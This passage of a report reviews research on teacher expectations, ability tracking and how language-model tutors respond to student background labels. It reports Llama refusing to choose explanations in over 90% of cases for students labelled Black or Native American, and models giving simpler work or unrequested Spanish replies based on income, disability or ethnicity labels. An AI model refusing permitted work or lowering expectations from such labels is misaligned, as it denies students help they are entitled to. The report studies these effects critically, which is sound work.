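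Raudenbush also found that his average combined very different results, depending on how long teachers had known their students when they heard about the bloomers. In the four experiments where teachers heard before meeting them, the effect was 0.32, enough for about 63% of bloomers to outscore the average student in the comparison group. After one week of contact it was 0.26, and after two weeks 0.08. In the eight experiments where teachers had known their students for longer, it was −0.04, which is effectively zero.

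Teachers who already knew their students probably did not believe the lists, which would explain the near-zero result. In one experiment that began months into the school year, 61% of the teachers later said that the test information had not led them to expect any improvement. The result therefore shows that a label has little influence on teachers who have first-hand evidence, but it is very weak evidence about what happens to a student once a teacher does hold a low expectation. The effect also reappeared in seventh grade, when many American students move to a school where the teachers don't know them. Raudenbush cautions that the researchers who reached teachers early also tended to make the false information more convincing, for instance by falsifying past grades as well as IQ scores, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

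### The case that teachers are mostly right

In these experiments the researchers deceived the teachers. Teachers ordinarily base their expectations on what students have done, and Jussim argues that this makes the expectations fairly accurate. To study such expectations, researchers ask teachers about their students early in the year and test the students at the end. They then check whether the teachers' answers help predict the test scores once earlier achievement, motivation and background are accounted for.

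Low expectations usually lower achievement, but not by much. When a teacher expects one standard deviation more of a student, that student typically finishes 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher than past results would suggest. Jussim estimates that two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectations and later achievement exists because teachers' expectations are accurate, and the rest because they are self-fulfilling. For example, if students whom a teacher rates one standard deviation higher end the year 0.6 standard deviations ahead, this estimate implies that they would have been 0.40 to 0.45 ahead anyway and that the teacher's expectation added the other 0.15 to 0.20. For grades, the split is closer to half and half, because teachers' expectations can affect their marking as well as students' learning.

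Even the range of 0.1 to 0.2 may be too high. In *Teacher Expectations*, a chapter of the book *Social Perception and Social Reality*, Jussim compares every numerical study he knows of that followed teachers' own expectations. The simple average is 0.17, but weighting the studies by size lowers it to 0.07. Larger studies found much smaller effects, probably because small studies with unimpressive results are seldom published. *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2017) extends the argument from teachers to social stereotypes, and concludes that expectations mostly reflect reality instead of causing it. Critics and advocates disagree less about IQ than their tone suggests. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy* observes that critics put the effect at zero and advocates seldom put the correlation much above 0.2.

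If teachers' expectations are mostly sound forecasts, a good forecast by a program may do little harm too, which gives some support to people who want a tutor to use a student's background. Jussim and Harber also find that the effects of teachers' expectations are more likely to fade than to build up as students move from teacher to teacher.

They add an exception, though, and it concerns the students this whole debate is about. Some of the largest effects on record come from Black students, students from poorer families and students with a history of low achievement. Jussim holds this conclusion more tentatively than the others, since fewer studies bear on it. But if it is right, an average over all students understates what a low expectation does to the students most likely to meet one. (On first language there is little to go on. Rubie-Davies and Li (2025), in *When my teachers think I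 can, then I know I can*, searched for research on teachers' expectations of students learning an additional language and located only 28 studies.)

Researchers also disagree about whether teachers expect less of such students than their work warrants. Jussim reports that demographic differences in expectations mostly disappear once researchers account for achievement, except that teachers assume girls try harder. Timmermans and colleagues conclude that teachers favour students from richer families, but they call the evidence on ethnicity and sex inconsistent. The two agree about disability. Timmermans and colleagues find that teachers expect less than they should of students with special needs, and Jussim suggests that diagnostic labels such as ADHD influence teachers because they look scientific, even though schools often apply them wrongly. This is another reason to send a tutor an instruction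 instead of a diagnosis.

These reviews also don't settle whether low expectations hurt students more than high ones help them. In 2007 Jussim thought the evidence suggested that high expectations help more than low ones hurt. The later chapter describes the matter as unclear, because several other studies found the opposite.

### Two teachers and one student

Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2018), in *Teacher Expectations Matter*, separated the effect of teachers' expectations on students from teachers' ability to predict how students will do. They used an American survey of students who were in tenth grade in 2002. The survey asked each student's maths and English teachers how far they expected the student to go in school, and recorded who had finished a four-year degree by 2012. The main analysis covers 6,060 students.

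The two teachers disagreed about slightly more than a fifth of the students, with only one of them expecting a degree. Both presumably knew the student's grades and general promise, so their disagreement may have come from something fairly trivial, such as how talkative the student was in one teacher's class. If students did better when one of their teachers happened to be more hopeful, the hope itself probably helped.

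Papageorge and colleagues found that students were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to finish a degree when a teacher expected them to. They controlled for the other teacher's expectation, ninth-grade marks, test scores, family income, mother's education and school. Teachers rarely switch from not expecting a degree to expecting one. A more realistic rise of 10 or 20 points in a teacher's confidence would increase the chance of a degree by 1.4 or 2.8 points, from an average of 45%. The elasticity is about 0.12, so expectations 10% higher lead to about 1.2% more degrees.

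This is still not an experiment, so one teacher may have known something real that the other did not, such as an undiagnosed learning disability. Papageorge and colleagues found that teachers did not disagree more about students who were much better at one subject than the other. They also got similar estimates when they replaced a teacher's view of the student with how optimistic that teacher was about other students. Both checks make the causal reading more believable. But the analysis left out students without separate maths and English teachers, including many in remedial or special education, who are among the students a tutor is most likely to underestimate.

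Other results suggest how teachers' expectations might influence students. By twelfth grade, students whose tenth-grade teachers had expected them to earn a degree were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to expect one themselves. They also did twenty to thirty minutes more homework a week and had slightly higher marks. Lenient marking could explain the higher marks, but it would not explain the extra homework.

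### When an accurate expectation does harm

Teachers in this survey expected about 64% of students to earn a degree, but only 45% did. They were too optimistic about every group, though white teachers were less so about Black students than about white students. White teachers' expectations of Black students were therefore more accurate, and if optimism helps students, this put Black students at a disadvantage.

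Suppose two students would each have a 45% chance of finishing college if their teachers' opinions had no influence. One has a teacher who puts the chance at 45%, and the other has a teacher who puts it at 65%. In a simplified version of Papageorge and colleagues' model, with only one teacher,

chance of finishing = chance without influence + 0.14 × (teacher's expectation − chance without influence).

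The first student's chance stays at 45%, while the second student's rises by 0.14 × 20 = 2.8 points, to 47.8%. The first teacher's forecast is exactly right and the second's is 17 points too high, even though the second teacher helped their student more. If teachers like the first mostly teach one group and teachers like the second mostly teach another, a gap opens between groups that started out equal, and checking the first teacher's accuracy would not reveal the cause.

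Low expectations need not come from hostility. *Do teacher expectations matter?*, a Brookings article for a general audience by one of the researchers, suggests that some white teachers recognize the obstacles a Black student faces but overestimate how much they will hold the student back. A language model could make the same error if its prompt includes "low-income family".

This is a problem for the argument that a tutor should use whatever makes its estimate more accurate, because Phelps's weighted average gives the best forecast only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. It is equally a problem for a simple version of the opposite view, that a tutor should judge only the student's work, because such a tutor could also make accurate and discouraging predictions about students whom earlier schools had taught badly.

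A tutor should still estimate each student's current algebra as accurately as possible. The teachers were optimistic about a goal several years away, which students can work towards. A tutor uses its estimate of whether a student can expand a bracket today to choose the next problem, and if the estimate is too high, that problem will be too hard. A designer can still have the tutor plan for every student to reach equations with brackets on both sides by June.

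Papageorge and colleagues tested whether such optimism sets students up to fail. They found that, on average, fewer students started college without finishing when teachers expected them to earn a degree. Jussim thinks that simply telling teachers to expect a lot of everybody is unworkable, because high expectations raise achievement only when the school provides the support to meet them.

### Younger students

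Hill and Jones studied the fourth to eighth grades in North Carolina, where teachers had to rate every student's mastery of maths and reading on a four-level scale. They estimated how generously each teacher rated students, using only other years' classes, and then followed individual students as they moved between more and less generous teachers. An expectation one level higher raised a student's score on the state test by about 0.07 standard deviations. The tests were multiple-choice and the teachers did not mark them, so biased marking cannot explain the result. The following year's teacher made no difference to a student's score this year, as one would expect if the method works. However, generous raters may also differ from strict ones in other ways that help students, and the teachers gave their ratings at the end of the year, just after the test.

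The gain did not last into later grades, which fits Jussim's view but seems to conflict with the long-run effects on college. Both findings may be true, since a tenth-grader who starts to see college as realistic may apply regardless of next year's test scores.

Neither study looks separately at expectations that are too low. Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) did so in *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, with 1,026 first-graders in 64 German classes. They predicted each teacher's expectations from the student's test results, general cognitive ability and motivation, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted expectations as the teacher's error. They called an expectation too high or too low if the error exceeded one standard deviation, and about 15% of expectations fell into each group. The table compares these students' end-of-year results with those of similar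 students whose teachers had judged them about right.

| | Expectation too low | Expectation too high |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.42 standard deviations lower | 0.25 higher |
| Maths | 0.10 lower (could be chance) | 0.14 higher |

The reading result is the most direct evidence here that low expectations lower achievement, and it is large for a single school year. But the tests and questionnaires explained only about 35% of the variation in teachers' expectations, and some of the rest must come from things that teachers correctly noticed and the researchers did not measure. For example, a teacher may expect less of a six-year-old who never practises reading at home, and the child may fall behind because of the lack of practice rather than anything the teacher does.

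Gentrup and colleagues filmed lessons in 19 of the classes to see how teachers' expectations might affect students. Children whose teachers overrated them got more comments on their work and fewer on their behaviour, and the comments on their work were more often positive. Yet these differences explained almost none of the effect of expectations on achievement. If anything, teachers explained mistakes in slightly more detail to the children they underrated. Harber's experiments did find that people withheld feedback, but those experiments varied the writer's supposed race, not the teacher's expectations.

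### Raising teachers' expectations

If low expectations hold students back, raising those expectations should help. Timmermans and colleagues describe a review of 19 programmes that tried to do this by training teachers to behave differently, making them aware of the problem or changing the beliefs behind it. On average, the programmes raised expectations by 0.38 standard deviations and achievement by 0.30. The kind of training seemed to matter less than whether the teachers supported it. The studies varied widely in quality.

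The second number is suspiciously close to the first. If the whole gain in achievement came from higher expectations, raising expectations by one standard deviation would raise achievement by about 0.8. Studies that follow ordinary classrooms estimate 0.1 to 0.2. Either the weaker studies overestimate the gain, or most of it came from something else in the training, such as better teaching. The second explanation would be welcome to someone building a tutor, because a program can adopt a teaching practice without anyone having to decide what the tutor should expect of each student.

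A recent review, *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025), makes much bigger claims. It cites an average effect of 0.58 from nine earlier meta-analyses, and argues that even this hides how much teachers differ. It reports average differences of 0.92 between teachers who accept stereotypes and those who don't, 0.85 between teachers who treat high and low achievers very differently and those who treat them alike, and 0.87 between teachers who expect great progress from a whole class and those who expect little.

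The comparisons behind these effects include how dogmatically teachers behaved, how often they asked open questions and how highly they rated their students' homes, so these are not effects on achievement. The evidence also comes from only three research programmes, one of them Rubie-Davies's own, because the review required at least three articles from the same researcher. Its results on achievement vary. Students of high-expectation teachers were ahead by 0.97 in reading progress in a study of nine teachers and by 0.36 in reading achievement in a later study of 31.

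In the review, teachers' expectations had an effect of about 0.4 on reading and maths in classes where students said the teacher treated high and low achievers very differently. The effect was about zero in classes where students saw little difference in treatment. A teacher's low expectations may therefore do no harm if they don't change how the teacher treats students.

### What carries over to a tutor

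None of these studies tests whether students respond to what a program seems to expect of them, but they suggest which parts of the effect depend on a human being. In 1973 Rosenthal proposed four ways an expectation reaches a student, and Gentrup and colleagues and Hill and Jones still use his list. Teachers may be warmer to students they expect more of, give them better feedback, teach them harder material and give them more chances to answer. An AI tutor can vary all of these through its tone, its comments, its choice of problems and the timing of its hints.

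The choice of problems should affect learning whether a teacher or a software tutor makes it. A ninth-grader who gets a year of equations like 3x = 12 will not learn to expand brackets, and hints that arrive before she has had time to think will also limit what she learns. Neither effect depends on her knowing or caring what the tutor expects. A 1985 review of the four routes found that harder material and warmth had the strongest links with both expectations and results, while the evidence on feedback was contradictory.

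It is less certain that a tutor's warmth affects achievement than that the work it sets does. Part of the benefit that Papageorge and colleagues found seems to come from changes in students' own ambitions, and students may not change those because a chatbot sounds confident in them. But they may also trust a chatbot more than a teacher because they think it has no favourites. An experiment could test this by giving students the same problems and corrections while varying only how much the tutor appears to expect of them. Until then, the case against a tutor with low expectations rests mainly on the work it sets.

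Teachers' mistakes also have limits that a tutor's may lack. Jussim reports that self-fulfilling prophecies are stronger among rigid teachers, who do not revise a first impression, and a line about family income in a language model's prompt is just as fixed. Students also normally get a new teacher each year, who may judge them differently. When students in North Carolina kept the same teacher for two years, a high expectation in the first year had a larger effect on their scores in the second. If low expectations work the same way, a tutor that carries an underestimate from one grade to the next could do more damage than a single teacher.

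## Whether sorting students by level helps or holds them back

Schools already carry estimates of students from year to year through tracking, which means placing them in separate classes, groups or courses by estimated ability or past results. An adaptive tutor does much the same when it gives one ninth-grader equations with brackets on both sides and keeps another on 3x = 12, except that it sorts students individually. Researchers have studied tracking in schools for decades and still disagree about whether it helps.

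Critics of tracking, the best known of whom is the American education researcher Jeannie Oakes, argue that teachers expect little of lower tracks and therefore teach them a thinner curriculum. *Accelerating Opportunity* (Dee and Huffaker, 2024), which reviews this research, adds that novice teachers more often get the lower classes. Poor, Black and Hispanic students have on average had fewer opportunities to learn, so tracking by past results also separates students by background, even if no one intends it.

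Defenders of sorting reply that a teacher with a wide range of students has to aim at the middle, which loses some students and bores others. If the students are at a similar level, the middle suits nearly all of them. Both sides could be right, because lessons in a lower class may be at the right level but of lower quality.

### Separate classes that helped

Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2008), in *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking*, ran an experiment in 121 Kenyan primary schools. Sixty schools sorted first-graders into a lower or an upper class by initial achievement, and the other 61 assigned them to classes at random. After 18 months, students in the schools that sorted by achievement scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, with gains at every level. They kept that lead for at least a year after the programme ended.

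Students near the median help explain why. Those who scored just above it joined the upper class and had stronger classmates than the almost identical students who scored just below it and joined the lower class. Strong classmates help, so the students in the upper class should have gained more if nothing else had differed, but both groups gained about equally. Duflo and colleagues infer that teachers in the lower classes taught at a level their students could follow, which made up for the weaker classmates.

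In a later version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues add that tracking should help weak students most where teachers have reason to aim lessons at the top students in a mixed class. The weakest students then get lessons meant for stronger classmates until they are taught separately. Weak students should gain less from separation where teachers already aim lower.

*Can Tracking Raise the Test Scores of High-Ability Minority Students?* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) studied separate classes for strong students in a large Florida district. Any school with at least one gifted fourth-grader created a special class and filled most of its seats with the other students who had scored highest on the previous year's tests. Card and Giuliano compared students who had just won a seat with students who had just missed one. Black and Hispanic students in the special classes gained 0.5 standard deviations in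 reading and maths, a very large effect. White students gained little, according to NBER's *Tracking the Gifted Boosts High-Achieving Minorities* (2016).

Students who stayed in ordinary classes did no worse. Better teachers and stronger classmates explained only about a tenth of the gain for students in the separate classes. Card and Giuliano attribute the rest to an escape from obstacles such as low teacher expectations and peer pressure, which they think had held these students back in ordinary classes. They reached that explanation largely by ruling out others. The Fordham Institute, an American think tank that welcomed the result, calls the explanation plausible but hard to prove. The study also cannot show how a separate class affects the weakest students, because the district created these classes only for high achievers.

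### Finding students whom adults overlook

The same district had relied on parents and teachers to refer children for gifted assessment, then began to screen every child. *Can Universal Screening Increase the Representation of Low Income and Minority Students* (Card and Giuliano, 2015) reports that many more poor and minority students then met the standard for entry, which had not changed. Parents and teachers had been overlooking Black and Hispanic students, students on free or reduced-price lunches, students still learning English, and girls. According to Tempo's *Universal Screening for Gifted Education*, participation among underrepresented groups rose by 180%, nearly tripling.

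The district suspended screening in 2010 to save money. The disparities came back as large as before, according to an article by the economist Susan Dynarski excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*. The gap narrowed when screening started and widened when it stopped, so a change in the students is unlikely to explain both shifts.

Tests have biases of their own, but in this district they missed fewer able students from poor families than adults' referrals did.

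### A remedial class that held students back

Dee and Huffaker's study supports the critics. The Sequoia Union High School District, near San Francisco, normally put ninth-graders who were well below grade level in a course called Algebra Readiness. It moved more slowly than Algebra I, covered easier material and did not count towards the maths requirements of the district or California's public universities. In 2019 the district randomly assigned half of 1,039 students to mixed-level Algebra I classes instead of their usual courses. About one in six of the 1,039 would normally have taken Algebra Readiness.

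Among the weakest students, those who took Algebra I scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in maths two years later than those who took the remedial course. By the end of high school, 21% of the Algebra I group had completed Algebra II, compared with 9% of the remedial group. The weaker students' presence in Algebra I did not lower their classmates' scores.

Algebra I was hard for the students placed in it instead of the remedial course. About half had to repeat it or take a bridging course in tenth grade, while the other half went on to geometry. Only one student from the remedial course took geometry that year. Dee and Huffaker conclude that the students who didn't advance to geometry did no worse than those in the remedial course, who had been delayed from the start.

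The district placed students in the remedial class based on their middle-school courses and their best result on three tests rather than on teachers' impressions, under a California law meant to limit such discretion. Placing students fairly did not make up for a course that did not help them advance.

The mixed classes combined the harder course with extra support for teachers. The eight teachers, most of them volunteers, got about 15 days of training, coaching and an extra planning period. Earlier studies generally found that moving weak students into algebra sooner harmed them, so the extra support may have been essential. Students who were only slightly behind would normally have taken Algebra I with a second period of maths each day. In the mixed classes they lost that period, and fewer of them finished geometry by the end of tenth grade.

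### San Francisco removes algebra and brings it back

In 2014, San Francisco's schools stopped offering Algebra I in eighth grade and moved almost all students to taking it in ninth, to avoid sorting middle schoolers into fast and slow courses. Some parents objected that their children would no longer reach calculus in time for college applications, and a group of families sued.

Mission Local (2026) reports that after a district stopped separating students at one point in their maths courses, participation in advanced placement maths fell by 15% and wide racial gaps remained. Its claim that the policy had the opposite of its intended effect goes too far. The fall did not last, because the district later added other ways to accelerate, and the researchers behind the figures told Education Week (2023) that the gaps had been very large before the change. The policy neither created the gaps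 nor closed them, since students could still take different routes later.

The district has since tested several ways of bringing algebra back. Three schools put all their eighth-graders in Algebra I instead of the usual course, Math 8. Six others offered algebra as an elective on top of Math 8. Schwartz (2026) reports in *A New Approach to Algebra in 8th Grade* that students who took both courses gained almost a full extra year of learning on state tests compared with similar students who took only Math 8. About 9% of them had to retake algebra in ninth grade, compared with 19% of those who had taken only algebra. Schwartz reports no test score gain for the algebra-only students over similar students, but K-12 Dive quotes Dee, one of the researchers, as finding substantial gains for them too.

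Students who took both courses had chosen to do twice as much maths, so they may have been keener in ways the researchers could not measure. The extra period raised scores, but strong students gained more than weak ones, so it would not by itself close the gap between them.

In March 2026 San Francisco's school board voted to offer algebra to eighth-graders across the district. The district's announcement of the plan, *Shaping Math Learning Together* (SFUSD, 2026), describes automatic enrolment at 19 schools. Unless they opt out, students who meet the academic criteria take algebra alongside regular eighth-grade maths, for a total of 440 minutes of maths a week instead of 220. Other students can choose algebra as an elective.

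Like universal screening, automatic enrolment lets strong students in without a teacher's recommendation or a parent who knows which form to fill in. Dee says earlier studies found that it increased Black and Latino enrolment. But it reaches only students who are already prepared. In the schools that offered the elective, just 13% of students from underrepresented minorities met the criteria. Dee proposes improving maths teaching before eighth grade.

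### Mixed classes in England

English secondary schools often group students by level separately for each subject, a practice called setting. *The Student Grouping Study* (Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared maths results at 62 schools that used sets with results at 27 similar schools that taught students of all levels together. It followed 14,877 students from age 11 to 13. The table compares the results of students in mixed classes with those of students in schools with sets.

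| Students | Maths results in mixed classes, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.05 lower (could be chance) |
| Lowest third by earlier results | 0.04 higher (could be chance) |
| Eligible for free school meals | 0.01 higher (could be chance) |
| Highest third by earlier results | 0.14 lower |

Mixed classes narrowed the gap between strong and weak students, but mainly because the strong students learned less. Weak students in mixed classes were also 0.19 standard deviations less confident in maths. Hodgen and colleagues had expected sorting students by level to harm weak students' results and confidence, so wishful thinking does not explain the findings.

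The schools had chosen their own systems, and about 30% of students dropped out of the analysis. Inspectors had also given "Outstanding" ratings to more of the schools that used sets, so better teaching may account for part of the difference. In Tes' *Why mixed-ability teaching is down, but not out*, Hodgen said he hoped schools would not change overnight because of the study.

Lesson observations suggest that the strong students fell behind because mixed classes moved at about the pace of a bottom set. Students who finished early got extension problems, but these often had little to do with the lesson and the class rarely discussed them. This fits the Kenyan theory well. Separate classes should help weak students most if teachers of mixed classes aim at the top, but should mainly help strong students if teachers aim near the bottom, as these English teachers seem to have done.

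### What the lower group gets

Low sets in England also differed from Sequoia's remedial course. Every student in England is entitled to the whole maths curriculum, so a bottom set formally covers the same material, but more slowly. Of the 68 heads of maths at schools with sets who answered a survey, 13 said they tended to assign subject experts to lower sets, and 6 to higher sets. Lower sets there were less likely to have the weak teaching that Oakes criticised. These conditions do not fully protect students in lower sets, since an earlier study by members of the same team found that students in higher sets progressed more.

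What the lower group learns seems to matter more than how schools choose its members. Sequoia placed students by tests and still held them back, because algebra leads to geometry and geometry to Algebra II, and a student who misses the first step can rarely catch up. Better placement matters most for students whom adults would otherwise overlook, as in Florida. But these studies differ in country, age and subject, and none changed one of these while keeping the rest the same.

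Schools also find it hard to move students once they have placed them. NFER's *Best Practice in Setting* describes a large trial in England of changes meant to make setting fairer. So many schools struggled to carry out the changes that the trial could not establish whether the changes worked. Timetables were one obstacle, according to Hodgen and colleagues, because a student cannot move to a maths set that meets during their French lesson.

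### Sorting without classmates

Because an AI tutor isn't bound by a school timetable, it can move a student up after one answer and back down after the next, and it can treat her as advanced in geometry and a beginner in algebra. In Kenya, students in the lower-level class gained from teaching at their level but lost the benefit of stronger classmates. A student who works alone with a tutor gets that gain without the loss, as long as she still spends the rest of the day in a mixed class. The argument for sorting by level is therefore stronger for tutors than for schools.

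But teaching a student at his current level can keep him behind. Suppose he starts ninth grade on seventh-grade maths and learns one grade's worth a year. He will finish high school having completed only tenth-grade maths, even if the tutor matches every problem perfectly to what he can do. To catch up, he would have to cover six years of work in four, which requires more time, as in San Francisco, or a way to skip what he doesn't need.

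The usual rules for mastery can make it hard for students to skip material they already know. With the typical knowledge-tracing values given earlier, a new student needs at least three answers on each skill before the tutor treats it as mastered. A tutor that checks twenty skills from earlier grades will therefore set at least sixty problems before it reaches ninth-grade work, even for a student who already knows all twenty. If it instead starts with 3(2x + 4) = 18 and goes back only when the student makes a mistake, the only review needed may be ten minutes on 3(x + 4).

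Parents and researchers can see a remedial class on a school's timetable, but they are much less likely to notice that an AI tutor has kept one student on fifth-grade fractions since October. The student's answers won't reveal this problem either, because answers to easy questions don't show whether the student could do harder ones.

### Below-grade work on learning platforms

*Accelerate, Don't Remediate*, a report by the American education organisation TNTP, uses data from Zearn, an online maths platform that a quarter of American elementary students use. It compares classes that went back over earlier grades' material with classes that started on the current grade's work and filled gaps as they came up. Zearn reports that students who started on the current grade's work completed 27% more grade-level lessons than students at the same starting level who went back over earlier material.

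That result is partly true by definition, since time spent on third-grade lessons can't be spent on fourth-grade ones. More informatively, Education Week (2021) reports that these classes had half as many problems that students kept getting wrong after several tries. In a follow-up that eSchool News (2022) summarises, students struggled 17% less when they stayed with their own grade's work. Nobody assigned the classes at random, so teachers may have given earlier-grade lessons to classes they could see were struggling. Zearn also has a commercial or reputational interest in showing that its approach works.

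The difference between groups is harder to explain away. Students of colour and students from low-income families were more likely to get earlier grades' work even after they had succeeded at their own grade's. Zearn says high-poverty schools were nearly twice as likely to send students back. *Teachers are being told to "accelerate" learning*, a blog post critical of the TNTP report, objects that the gap is only about 6 percentage points and that a stretched chart makes it look enormous. Both descriptions can be accurate. If they refer to the same comparison, the rates must be roughly 7% and 13%, a difference that affects few students but is serious for those it does affect.

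Teachers and schools, rather than the software, apparently decided to go back a grade. When a student gets stuck, Zearn's program offers another example or method, and after a couple of rounds it alerts the teacher, according to LA School Report.

Education Week (2022) reports that on ReadWorks, an online reading platform, high-achieving students in mostly low-income schools were less likely to get grade-level work than low-achieving students in richer schools. Yet students answered only slightly fewer questions correctly on grade-level work than on easier work. A tutor trained on such records could likewise give easier work to students in low-income schools, even without knowing any student's income.

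Software could use both of the methods that schools have used to find overlooked students. A tutor could do universal screening by giving every student a grade-level problem each week, whatever its current estimate of the student's level. The Taipei tutor's compulsory harder problems were a similar safeguard. A tutor could also copy automatic enrolment by moving a student up after a success unless the student or a teacher objects. A student who is far behind will fail many of the weekly problems, but will lose only a few minutes a week. The tutor could also report to the teacher how long each student has been working below grade level, alongside the share of right answers. A teacher who sees only "92% correct" will probably leave the student alone, but adding "six weeks on fifth-grade work" gives the teacher a reason to step in.

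## What tutoring models do when told who the student is

A tutor that runs on a language model may treat students unequally because of one line in its prompt, even if their school records are the same. Researchers look for this with a paired test, in which they give a model the same work twice, change only the description of the student, and compare the replies. For our two ninth-graders, that would mean submitting the algebra with the dropped factor once with "low-income" in the description and once with "high-income". A language model's replies vary from one run to the next, so a difference within one pair could be chance. If the replies differ consistently across hundreds of pairs, the description is almost certainly the cause.

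### Choosing between explanations

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) gave language models several explanations of the same subject, from elementary to advanced, and asked which was best for a particular student. The prompt described the student with one of 27 background labels, such as "female", "low-income" or "neurodivergent". The texts included news stories at three levels for people learning English, and competition maths problems, with solutions, at five levels of difficulty. The three main models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024.

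Labels of every kind changed the models' choices, but often not in the direction a stereotype would suggest. GPT-4o chose simpler versions of the news stories for female students than for male ones, but harder versions for disabled students than for able-bodied ones. When it wrote explanations, it did the reverse in both cases. Gemini and Llama went against stereotype for every kind of background when they chose between texts. But all three models followed stereotypes about disability, income and national origin when they wrote their own explanations. A designer therefore could not correct these models by making everything slightly harder for students with a given label.

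The maths problems are the most relevant to tutoring because a higher level meant a harder task, not just harder prose. GPT-4o's choices on them followed much the same pattern as on the news stories, so a label can affect how difficult the task is as well as how it is worded.

But an easier choice may not always reflect a lower expectation. To check their method, Weissburg and colleagues also described some students as beginners, average or experts. Many of the models chose unexpectedly low levels for both experts and high-income students. GPT-4o's justification was that advanced students are best suited to "high-level" explanations, but it may have interpreted the phrase as meaning a brief overview. The models did not make this mistake when they wrote their own explanations, which ranged from about a seventh-grade reading level for a child to well beyond university level for an expert.

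Weissburg and colleagues also compared kinds of background, and found the strongest bias for income and disability and the weakest for race and sex. That ranking is hard to trust because of how they scored each label. They took the label's average, subtracted the average for all labels of the same kind, and divided by the standard deviation of those labels' averages. This preserves the order of the labels but loses most of the information about how far apart they are. For example, if there are only two labels of a kind, and a model writes at grade 10.0 for one and grade 10.1 for the other, they score −1 and +1. They would get the same scores if the model wrote at grades 8 and 12.

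Llama also refused to choose any explanation in more than 90% of cases when the student was labeled Black or Native American, and in fewer than 20% for every other label. Weissburg and colleagues left these refusals out of their scores. In a real tutor, the refusals might matter more than the scored choices, because an explanation that is slightly too easy helps a student more than no explanation.

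### Writing an explanation

When GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student, it used the example of swapping apples for oranges with a friend. For a high-income student, it mentioned international business and investments. The models also often answered Hispanic students in Spanish, although the prompt was in English and nobody had asked for a translation.

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, tested how much the language itself changes. They invented 100 Indian and 100 American students, each with seven or eight traits. One Indian student might be a low-income man from a big city who went to an English-medium school and now attends an Indian Institute of Technology (IIT), an elite engineering college. GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B explained problems from a maths benchmark and from India's engineering entrance exam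 to these students. The researchers scored the explanations with three readability formulas, which estimate the American school grade needed to read a text. They also had the models choose between ready-made explanations, as in the earlier study.

Income had the most consistent effect. All four models gave low-income students simpler explanations than high-income students, with gaps of 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. This means an explanation for a high-income student would be more complex than one for a low-income student about 56% of the time at the smallest gap and 72% at the largest. But the 0.81 gap comes from a task in which Qwen played the student and chose an explanation for itself, so it is weak evidence about how a tutor would behave. When models wrote explanations for the same set of problems, the largest gap was 0.42.

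The differences look modest when measured in grade levels. On the entrance exam problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones. For American students, the figures were 11.2 and 10.6. Disability had a slightly larger effect than income on the American profiles, where the same model wrote at grade 11.3 for able-bodied students and 10.6 for disabled ones. GPT-OSS, however, wrote more complex explanations for Indian students with a disability than for those without one.

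Race and caste had few significant effects on their own after Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. One exception was GPT-4o, which wrote more simply for partly Hispanic students than for White ones. Students at historically Black colleges got simpler explanations than students at Ivy League universities, by 0.28 standard deviations. The prestige of the college probably explains most of this gap, because students at community colleges got simpler explanations by nearly as much (0.24). The gap is therefore weak evidence that a model can ignore a student's race and still respond to a proxy for it.

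The effects grew when several disadvantages were combined. Explanations for high-income students at an IIT were 1.15 grades more complex than those for low-income students at state colleges, compared with a gap of 0.43 grades for income alone. Only about ten of the 100 invented students would fall into each of those two groups, so their other traits may account for part of the difference. The paper's headline figure of 2.55 grades compares the most privileged profiles with the most marginalised, so it is a maximum rather than a typical result. The paper also calls the language of a student's schooling the largest single influence in India, which is inconsistent with the effects it reports for language of only 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations, well below the largest ones for income.

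### What a reading grade measures

Gupta and colleagues illustrate their findings with two explanations Qwen wrote for one physics problem, about a lamp and a capacitor connected to an alternating current. One was for a high-income IIT student from a big city and the other for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area. The first scored 18.66 and the second 8.42, a gap of more than ten grades. This pair is extreme, and its description is unreliable because the second student's education is English-medium in the profile printed above the explanation but Hindi-medium in the caption.

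The two explanations differ much less in their physics than in their scores. Both divide 500 watts by 100 volts to get a current of 5 amps, then wrongly subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to find the voltage across the capacitor. Subtraction does not work here because, with alternating current, the two voltages peak at different times. The correct figure is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts. Some of the "college-level" explanation's score also comes from a long opening about the student's prestigious institution rather than physics. One difference that would matter to a student is that the simpler explanation used up the length limit on basic ideas before reaching the answer, while the other reached the correct angle of 60° despite its mistake.

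Readability formulas cannot detect any of this, because they count things like the length of words and sentences. One of the three that both studies used, the Flesch-Kincaid formula, is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The taxi problem from earlier shows how badly such a score can track challenge. The table gives the grade for the formal version, the plain version, and a formal version without the fixed $4 charge. (It counts each price as one word and ignores the dollar sign.)

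| Version | Equation to solve | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|
| "A taxi firm levies a fixed charge of $4 in addition to $2 per kilometre travelled..." | 4 + 2x = 18 | 7.4 |
| "A taxi costs $4 plus $2 for each kilometre..." | 4 + 2x = 18 | 1.9 |
| "A taxi firm levies a charge of $2 per kilometre travelled..." | 2x = 18 | 7.4 |

Plainer wording lowers the reading grade by more than five years without changing the algebra. Removing the fixed charge makes the algebra much easier, but the reading grade stays the same. A half-grade gap between what a model writes for rich and poor students therefore shows that it adjusted its language, but not that it set easier mathematics. A year of simpler wording could still leave a student with a smaller vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English may help students who read it poorly, but they object that the models inferred students' reading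 ability from a label, with no evidence of how well they read.

### What the prompts asked for

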